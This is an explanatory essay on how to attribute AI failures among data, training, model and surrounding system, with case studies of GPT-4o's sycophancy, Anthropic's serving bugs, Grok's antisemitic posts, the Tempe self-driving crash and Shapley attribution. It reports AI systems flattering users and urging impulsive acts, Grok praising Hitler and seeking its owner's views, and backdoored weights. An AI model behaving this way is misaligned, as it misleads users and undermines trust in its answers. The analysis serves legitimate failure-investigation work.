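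The seed explains why one copy scored a few points higher than another, but not the average fall of 56 points, which all the copies shared. The possible causes of that fall are the things the copies had in common, including the architecture and the training photographs. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger classifier that was first trained on a much bigger collection of images, and it averaged 55.5% on the pixelated pictures. BiT differs from ResNet-50 in both size and data, so this comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

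The researchers also fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random start. The models' performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from that camera, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a clinic that owns this camera might receive one of the better models or one of the worse ones, and the developer couldn't tell which from the standard test.

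D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they suspected, so the ink predicted cancer in the training pictures, and any model that made the best possible use of those pictures would learn to look for it. Two training runs should then produce the same defect. This suggests that engineers can check a failing model by retraining it several times with different seeds. If only some of the new models fail, the data allowed for a good one and the training procedure didn't reliably find it. If all of them fail in the same way, the cause is something they share, which could be the data or the design.

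One could still blame the data for the retinal models' failure, because they lacked pictures from the new camera. D'Amour and colleagues partly agree, since they say that training data often don't contain enough information to separate good models from bad ones. Creager (2023) goes further in his thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*. He writes that training data tend to be imperfect for the task at hand, and he heads his closing summary "All Data are Imperfect Data". But he also observes that standard training tends to pick up spurious features, which predict well in training but are unreliable afterwards.

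If all data are imperfect, imperfection can't explain why one retinal model did better than another trained on the same data. A more useful standard is that data are sound when a realistic training procedure can produce an acceptable model from them. The retinal photographs might meet that standard. Judging by the 50 copies, ImageNet doesn't meet it for heavily pixelated pictures, at least with ResNet-50 and ordinary training.

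### Learning from photographs with the wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In a photograph, the change can be too small for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these errors often come from patterns in the data that really do predict the right answer. Many researchers had previously regarded the errors as flukes.

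Their definitions are for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over the data. Now let an attacker add a change δ from a set Δ of permitted changes, choosing whichever one hurts most. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if it still agrees with the label on average:

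E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

For example, suppose each image consists of two numbers and both classes are equally common. The first number, x₁, equals the label y, and the second, x₂, equals 0.05y. Scaled to variance 1, the features are f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 20x₂. Each has a usefulness of 1, the highest possible. Now let an attacker change each number by up to 0.1. The attacker can lower the agreement of f₁ with the label from 1 to 0.9. For f₂, the scaling multiplies the change by 20, so the agreement can fall from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1, and the feature then points to the wrong class every time. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for its usefulness, so it does not favor f₁ over f₂.

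Ilyas and colleagues showed that real photographs contain features like f₂ by building a training set that looks completely mislabelled. Given a picture of a dog, for example, they chose another class at random, say cat, altered the picture very slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, and labelled it "cat". To a person it was still a dog with the wrong label. They trained a new classifier on a full set of these pictures, and it classified ordinary, unaltered photographs with good accuracy. What people could see in the training pictures was almost useless for predicting the labels, so the classifier must have learned from the tiny alterations, and what it learned must also be present in real pictures of cats. A person inspecting the training data would have missed these alterations, just as they would have missed the signal in the number lists used in subliminal learning.

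In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove the fragile features. They started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to fool it. For each original photograph, they took an unrelated one and adjusted it until this robust network's internal response to it matched the response to the original. The new images kept the features the robust network relied on and made other features uninformative. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier that resisted attacks much better than usual. When the researchers built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new classifier had almost no resistance.

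The but-for test therefore identifies both the data and the training method as causes. The model becomes more robust if developers change the images and keep ordinary training, or if they keep the original images and use adversarial training. They could also change the robustness requirement. The set Δ contains changes that people consider too small to matter, and ordinary training does not include that standard. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon" for this reason. If people wanted only correct labels on unaltered photographs, the fragile features would be an advantage. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, notes that removing them from the training data also lowered accuracy on natural images.

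If people want classifiers to ignore changes they can't see, the training objective is the most reasonable place to put the fault. The original photographs are labeled correctly, and the fragile patterns in them really are predictive. Adversarial training adds a requirement missing from ordinary training, that small changes shouldn't affect the prediction. Even fixing the problem through the data required a network that had already been trained adversarially.

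That conclusion relies on a fairly sharp difference between what people and classifiers can see, and the difference may be less sharp than it looks. The same philosophical paper reports an experiment in which people viewed images from two methods of making adversarial examples and agreed with the machine's labels at rates well above chance.

The theory itself has also drawn objections. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use these predictive features, and a classifier trained on them learns nothing that carries over to ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this in a footnote and claim only that fragile features are one cause of the vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) criticises them for explaining the vulnerability purely through the data. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's usefulness in terms of one labelled task, while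 the 2023 paper proposes comparing features across different kinds of training.

A newer explanation places more of the cause inside the model. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and vice versa. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they report only that changing robustness changed superposition. So the evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability, rather than just being correlated with it, comes from toy models.

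Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the two theories. He trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, then reconstruct them. He made 30 of the features strong and 70 weak, using the weak ones to represent non-robust features, and tested four settings for how rarely features appear. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings, while ordinary training dropped none at two of them.

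The match is striking, but the set-up makes it likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and Elimadi scaled the attacks to the overall size of the input, so a typical attack was several times larger than any weak feature. Keeping the weak features does little to help a network under such attacks. He also points out that his networks reconstruct numbers rather than classify images. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that researchers had no consensus on the basic mechanism, and an experiment on toy networks doesn't change that.

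### Rewarding agreeable answers

Ordinary image training omits something people want, but a training objective can also reward something they don't want. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version showed sycophancy, a tendency to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

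OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and highly rated answers become more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and developers decide how much weight each signal gets. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

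A made-up example shows how changing the weights can favor a flattering answer over an honest one. Suppose the main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while users' votes score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.54. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, even though the votes are the same.

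The buttons record whether a user liked an answer at the time, and the mistake was to give that too much influence over what the model learned. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly admits that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. One could call this a dataset fault, because the votes are data and they favoured agreeable answers, but nobody had to falsify or miscount a vote for this to happen.

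Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. OpenAI judged this test partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that it had just begun to use as a reward in training, so flattery would have improved the result. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the favourable user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

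The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour, leaving the model's weights unchanged. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

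Going back to the earlier version removed the faulty weights from ChatGPT but didn't show which part of the update had made them faulty. Besides the thumbs signal, the update included changes to memory and fresher data, and the rollback removed them all at once. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says each change may have contributed, even though each had looked beneficial on its own. To test the thumbs signal by itself, OpenAI would have to train the same update without it and compare the two models. OpenAI doesn't mention such a comparison in its account.

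## When does the fault lie in the system around the model?

OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's sycophancy by going back to the model's earlier weights. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, also complained that the answers had got worse, but Anthropic made all its repairs to the software that runs the models. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic attributes the decline to "infrastructure bugs alone". The postmortem doesn't mention the weights, but none of the repairs it describes would have changed them.

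### Three faults that looked like a worse model

On 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured these servers for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in a million tokens of text at once. At first the routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, and the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

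About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request. The requests weren't independent, though, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. One programmer could therefore get a long run of poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing.

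On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The software then occasionally gave a high probability to text that didn't belong, so an English answer might contain a word in Thai. The problem affected two of the larger models for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

Another fault affected the separate code that picks each word using the model's probabilities and normally ignores very unlikely words. Anthropic's software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable words, but on TPUs this method sometimes returned completely wrong results and could even drop the most probable word. Suppose the kitchenware shop's model gives the right answer, "thirty", a probability of 90%, "fourteen" 6% and everything else 4%. If the software drops "thirty" and rescales the rest, it will pick "fourteen" 60% of the time.

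An earlier workaround had hidden this fault. Anthropic added it in December 2024 after noticing that the most probable word sometimes disappeared, even at a setting that should always choose it. Engineers later found that parts of the calculation used numbers of different precision and so could produce different answers about which word was most probable. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the faulty approximate method. Anthropic confirmed the resulting errors in Haiku 3.5, suspected them in Opus 3, and couldn't reproduce them in Sonnet 4. It doesn't say what share of requests this fault or the stray characters affected.

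The evidence for the word-picking fault is good. Anthropic's engineers reproduced the error on TPUs with a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors. This was a but-for test of the hardware and its compiler, with no model involved. Anthropic publishes no such comparison for the routing fault, although it could presumably have sent identical questions to both kinds of server.

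Complaints started in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its usual tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routine change.

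Sonnet 4 would presumably have done well throughout if tested on a correctly configured server. Anthropic has since said that it will continuously run quality tests on the systems its customers use. It has also developed tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

### Grok's outdated instructions

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised a few days later. According to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company said the root cause was an update to code upstream of the bot, which was "independent of the underlying language model".

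The Grok update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed in place for 16 hours. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said it had accidentally added outdated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted other people's posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* adds that Grok then drew on existing posts even when they contained extremist views. On xAI's account, Grok only read the posts as input, which makes this a system fault in the three-level scheme. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, by contrast, had learned from what people wrote to it.

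If Grok behaved acceptably before the update and again after xAI removed the code, the update passes the but-for test, but the model could still be another cause. "Independent of the underlying language model" could mean that the update didn't change the model, which is plausible. It could also mean that the model played no part in the result, which would need separate evidence.

The instructions give some reason for doubt. Storyboard18 quotes instructions for Grok to tell it like it is, not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. None of these required praise of Hitler. A model could follow them by being blunt and informal without joining in when a post is antisemitic. Grok's model evidently did join in, at least with these instructions and posts.

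Engadget also reported Musk's own explanation, which was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That sounds more like a description of the model than of code upstream of it, although Musk may have meant the whole product. One way to test this would be to give several other language models the same instructions and posts. If they all produced similar answers, the instructions would look like the main problem, but if most refused, xAI's model would be partly at fault.

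A week after the incident, xAI described two more problems, both with its new model, Grok 4 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and returned the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought about something, it reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompts in response. By xAI's description, the search for Musk's views started in the model's reasoning, so the new prompts seem to mitigate this tendency without removing it from the weights.

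### Accidents in which no component breaks

Engineers in older fields have long argued about whether to look for a broken part after an accident. *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), by the MIT aeronautics professor Nancy Leveson, is a standard work of system safety. This branch of engineering tries to prevent accidents by analysing a whole system, including the people who run it. Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety, which are easy to confuse. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses.

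Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed while descending to Mars. As expected, its legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded. The programmers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had failed to consider how the two would interact.

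Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which a part stops performing its intended function. Making the legs or the software more reliable wouldn't have helped, because each was already doing what its specification required.

The kitchenware shop's mix-up with the trade customers' page could be a small accident of the same kind. Suppose the engineers specified only that the retrieval component return the page that best matches the customer's words, and that the model answer from whatever page it receives. Both components would have met their specifications, but nobody had required the retrieval component to check who was asking.

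*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI, using examples such as software that predicts where crimes will happen. Developers may adjust the model until it passes a mathematical test of fairness, but the result is still discriminatory if the police keep making more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol too heavily. Those arrest records can then become training data for the next model. An auditor who looked only at the next model might correctly call this a dataset fault, but the faulty data came from how people used the earlier system.

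Dobbe also takes from Leveson four conditions that any controller must meet, whether it is a person or a program. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an adequate picture of how the process behaves. These conditions are more useful to an investigator than general advice to consider the whole system, because each one can be checked.

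All this is difficult to apply to language models because they rarely have a complete specification. The lander's programmers had written requirements for the leg signals. xAI may or may not have had a rule for what Grok's model should do when an instruction tells it to match the tone of an antisemitic post. If there was a rule, the model may have broken it. If there was none, one can call the result an interaction accident, but only because nobody had decided what counts as a failure of the model. Dobbe makes a related point when he criticises large language models for lacking proper safety requirements.

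### Is safety ever a property of a model?

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that, with a few exceptions, a question about a model's safety is meaningful only if it specifies where and how people will use the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only a deadline reminder and a request to click. It is malicious because of the web page behind the link, which is not shown to the model. A model that refused to write any such email would also refuse a lot of ordinary office work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of known harmful addresses.

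The example works well for a model that sees only one request, but less well for one that also builds the fake login page and collects the passwords, because that model has much more evidence of what its user is doing. How much a model can know about its context depends on the system, which partly supports placing the fault there. But it also means the model's own judgment matters more as people give it larger tasks.

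Their claim is narrower than the title suggests, because the essay is mainly about misuse. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and hostile inputs. They accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are objectionable however they are used, and that models should refuse to produce them. They also say it makes sense to study models to understand the harm from relying on bad medical or legal advice.

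They originally listed intimate images made without a person's consent as an exception, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They then treated the images as an example of safety depending on context, but accepted that a developer may reasonably block all nude images to prevent the harmful ones. So a crude rule inside the model can be justified even where safety depends on context.

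### The crash in Tempe

A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows how hard it can be to decide which component of a system is at fault. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise.

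The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The table is condensed from the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software labelled Herzberg | Path it predicted |
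|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
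| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its label for an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. After each new label, it usually treated her as stationary or as travelling along a lane like traffic.

Fortune (2019) reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers". This is roughly right, but the NTSB's account is more complicated. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk as long as it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, but it never gave Herzberg that label. The cause of the wrong label lies in the perception software, and possibly in the data behind it. Discarding the earlier positions was a separate design choice, which Uber changed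 after the crash.

The software finally detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The car made no sound to alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software calculated that even the hardest braking Uber allowed wouldn't prevent a collision. Uber had designed it to sound an alert and slow the car gradually in that situation, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

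A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the earlier errors mattered more than the one-second delay. Uber limited the deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by 5 metres per second squared each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away and moving at 19.9 metres per second. It would have covered about 26 metres while the braking built up and another 16 before it stopped, or 42 in all. If the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly by then, the car could have stopped in time. The delay wouldn't have applied either, because the braking needed was within Uber's limits.

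The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had braked immediately under the same limits, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, though the lower speed might have mattered.

The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two incompatible, since their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In some of the successful runs, the car only had to slow down, which gave her time to get out of the way. Volvo had a stake in this result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the exact numbers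 may not be reliable.

While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of her time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

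The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing factors that it traced to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The operator had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of self-driving tests.

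Dobbe points out that most press coverage focused on the operator. Following Leveson, he treats an operator's error as a product of her working conditions. This is persuasive here because Uber made a single, easily bored person its main protection in an emergency, then gave her no warning when the emergency started. In terms of Dobbe's four conditions, the driving software represented Herzberg's movement poorly and had limited means to act, while the operator had the means to act but wasn't observing the road.

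Still, unlike the loss of the lander, the crash was only partly an interaction accident. The braking delay and the switch that disabled Volvo's brakes both worked as Uber had designed them. But the perception software mislabelled a pedestrian for more than five seconds, and the operator broke explicit instructions to monitor the road. Better perception, an attentive operator or Volvo's brakes might each have saved Herzberg, so the but-for test doesn't single out one fault.

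The NTSB's choice of a probable cause shouldn't settle the question of blame either. Its investigations don't assign fault or legal liability, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (Insurance Journal, November 2019) reported that the county attorney's office hadn't yet decided whether to charge the operator. Prosecutors later charged her, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber faced no criminal charge.

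### Dangers that move with the weights

The main objection to the system-safety view is that some dangerous abilities and tendencies stay with the model in any system that uses it. The gibberish backdoor in the poisoning experiments was in the weights, so a company that copied those weights into a new product would copy the backdoor too. BERT's preference for "nurse" would likewise appear in any program that used it to complete the sentence.

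*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes the moderate position that some safety measures belong in the model, others belong in the system or the setting where people use it, and choosing between them takes skill. This is sensible, but it concerns where to intervene, which can differ from where the fault lies. The extra line in the kitchenware shop's system prompt worked well, for example, although the fault was at another level.

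The objection is stronger in cases of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say that safety depends on context, but a criminal who has a copy of the weights chooses the context. He writes the system prompt, connects the tools and leaves out the developer's filters and monitoring. The risk then depends on the most harmful thing the model can do in any system he can build. That is still limited by his skill and equipment, and by defences such as email scanners. But a developer deciding whether to publish the weights can't rely on the safeguards in its own product, and has to find out what the model itself can do.

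Tendencies are harder to attribute to the model than abilities, because they can vary a lot with the system around it. For instance, the version of GPT-4o trained partly on insecure code seemed almost harmless until a system prompt asked for Python formatting. The tendency came from training and remained in the weights, but a company using a different system prompt might never have noticed it. To call a tendency persistent, a tester would need to run the same weights in several realistic systems and find the failure in most of them.

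In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe accepts that engineers can assess a model's reliability by itself, but argues that they can't conclude from this that the model is safe. Accurate face recognition can help a government persecute a minority, and a weather model that is often wrong can be safe in aviation because pilots get new measurements and are trained for sudden changes. Under system safety, engineers should first decide what the whole system must never do, then derive requirements for the model from that. If the model can't meet them, and nothing else in the system can make up for it, they should reconsider using the model.

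This works well for Uber, which knew what its car was for and could have required its perception software to keep track of a person crossing a road. It is harder for a company that sells one language model for thousands of purposes, most of which it can't foresee. Dobbe therefore calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, and for many safety-critical uses he recommends simpler models built for the task. People who expect general-purpose models to remain in use will probably find this unsatisfying, since developers still have to decide which of them to release.

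Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "system". Leveson and Dobbe include the model in the system, along with managers and regulators. In the three-level scheme, the system level is only what surrounds the model in use. A car with a cracked brake disc is an unsafe system, but the fault is in the disc. Similarly, Dobbe can be right that safety is a property of the whole system even if a particular failure, such as Grok 4's search for Musk's opinions, comes largely from the model.

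## How is a failure apportioned when several levels contributed?

When several faults contribute to a failure, as in the Tempe crash, people often want to know how much each one contributed, perhaps because they can't repair everything at once. This is hard to work out even when nobody disputes the facts, and an invented example with complete figures shows why.

Suppose the kitchenware shop's chatbot gives a wrong answer to 20% of refund questions. Its engineers consider three repairs: removing outdated policies from the fine-tuning data and retraining (D), switching to a base model that handles exceptions better (M), and making the retrieval component check whether the person asking is a trade customer (S). They build a version of the chatbot for each of the eight combinations of repairs, including no repairs, and measure how often each one fails.

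| Repairs made | Failure rate | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 |
| D | 14% | 6 |
| M | 16% | 4 |
| S | 8% | 12 |
| D and M | 6% | 14 |
| D and S | 6% | 14 |
| M and S | 7% | 13 |
| D, M and S | 2% | 18 |

### Where the but-for test breaks down

The engineers can apply the but-for test by starting from the broken chatbot and repairing one component. Repairing the system alone lowers the failure rate by 12 points, compared with 6 for the data and 4 for the model, so the system looks like the main cause. They could equally start from the fully repaired chatbot and undo one repair. Undoing the data repair raises the failure rate from 2% to 7%, while undoing either of the others raises it only to 6%, so the data repair helps most when the other two are already in place.

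The separate effects don't add up to the total either. Making all three repairs removes 18 points. The repairs remove 6, 4 and 12 points when each is made first, which adds up to 22, and 5, 4 and 4 points when each is made last, which adds up to 13.

Individual questions show where the discrepancy comes from. If the engineers asked a hundred questions, the twenty wrong answers might break down as follows, though other breakdowns could also fit all eight failure rates.

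| What would correct the answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The data repair only | 2 |
| The model repair only | 1 |
| The system repair only | 4 |
| Either the data repair or the system repair | 4 |
| Either the model repair or the system repair | 3 |
| The data and model repairs, but only together | 3 |
| Either the system repair, or the data and model repairs together | 1 |
| None of these | 2 |

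The but-for test works as intended for the seven answers that only one repair would correct. Either of two repairs would correct another seven, so both faults pass the test, and adding up their separate effects counts those answers twice. The shop can correct three more answers only by repairing both the data and the model. If the engineers change one component at a time, neither seems to matter, as with the two copies of the old returns policy.

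### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. To apply it to repairs, engineers list every order in which they could make them (six orders for three repairs), note how much each repair adds at its place in each order, and average each repair's contributions across all the orders.

| Order of repairs | Data | Model | System |
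|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, S | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| D, S, M | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| M, D, S | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| M, S, D | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| S, D, M | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| S, M, D | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Average | 5.67 | 4.17 | 8.17 |

For n repairs, let v(T) be the reduction that a set of repairs T achieves. The Shapley share of repair i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T that doesn't contain i, including the empty set, and |T| is the number of repairs in T. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the repairs in T come before i. For the data repair this gives

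(1/3)(6) + (1/6)(10) + (1/6)(2) + (1/3)(5) = 5.67

Apart from rounding, the shares add up to the 18 points that the repairs remove together. The last 2 points are unassigned because no available repair removes them.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, and a member who never changes the result gets nothing. Two members who make the same difference in every combination get the same share. Dividing two totals separately and adding each member's shares gives the same answer as dividing their sum.

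These conditions are less harmless than they sound, because the averaging assumes that every order of repair deserves equal weight. An engineer may already know that she will repair the retrieval component first because it takes an afternoon. If she repaired the data next, that would remove only 2 more points. She has no use for an average that includes the 10 points the data repair would have removed after the model repair.

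The shares also depend on how engineers count the repairs. Suppose the system repair consists of two jobs, neither of which has any effect without the other. If the engineers count them as two repairs, the system's combined share falls from 8.17 to 6.83 points, although the chatbot hasn't changed. Anyone who wants to make a level look less important can describe its repair as several interdependent jobs.

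Very different situations can also give the same shares. If either the data repair or the system repair would correct an answer on its own, each gets half the credit. The data repair and the model repair also get half each when an answer needs both. The shop can choose the cheaper repair in the first case but has to pay for both in the second, so the table of eight failure rates is more useful to it than the three averages.

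A share also depends on the particular repair. If a better retrieval component lowered the failure rate to 4% by itself, the system would probably get a larger share, even though the original fault was the same. The calculation also treats every wrong answer as equally bad, and leaves out what each repair costs and whether anyone could have noticed the fault earlier. So 8.17 out of 18 doesn't measure how much blame the people who built the retrieval component deserve.

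The figures are also hard to get. With a hundred questions, chance could easily produce the difference between 14% and 16%, so the engineers would need thousands of questions. They would have to train several versions for each combination of repairs that changes the data or the model, and ten possible repairs would make 1,024 combinations.

### Repairing an image-captioning system by hand

Most developers can't build every repaired version of a system to find out what went wrong. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) instead paid people to do a component's work correctly and fed the corrected output back into the system. This let them measure the effect of a repair before anyone had built it.

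One study examined a system that captions photographs in three steps. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the photograph. A language model, which never receives the photograph, turns the words into 500 possible captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the photograph and picks one. Workers corrected the detector's word list, removed captions that were clumsy or made no sense, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten. Other workers rated the final captions for 1,000 photographs.

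| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. But the reranker comes last, so it can avoid many of the earlier components' mistakes by choosing a different caption. The large gain therefore doesn't mean that most of the mistakes began in the reranker. The reranker also can't help when all ten captions are bad, which most workers thought was the case for 19.2% of the photographs.

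Workers could only remove the language model's bad captions, not write new ones, which also makes the small gain from repairing it hard to interpret. A repair that made the model produce better captions might have achieved much more.

Here the separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points gained by repairing everything. The components may still affect one another substantially, because overlapping gains in some captions can offset gains in others that appear only when components are repaired together. Nushi and colleagues describe a caption in which all three components contributed to the mention of a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector gave the word a low score, the language model put it in an unlikely sentence, and the reranker picked that sentence anyway. Calculating Shapley shares for the whole system would also require the results for each pair of repairs,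 which the main results don't include.

Some repairs made captions worse. For example, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers corrected the list, the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. For this picture, a simple but-for test would suggest that the detector's mistake had improved the caption.

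The same effect may appear in the overall figures. Correcting only the detector's words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only its words for objects raised the share to 69.1%, but correcting both kinds gave 68.0%. These drops are only 7 and 11 photographs in a thousand, so chance may explain them. Still, Nushi and colleagues plausibly attribute the trouble with activities to the language model, which sometimes couldn't use a correct word sensibly and produced phrases like "A woman holding an office".

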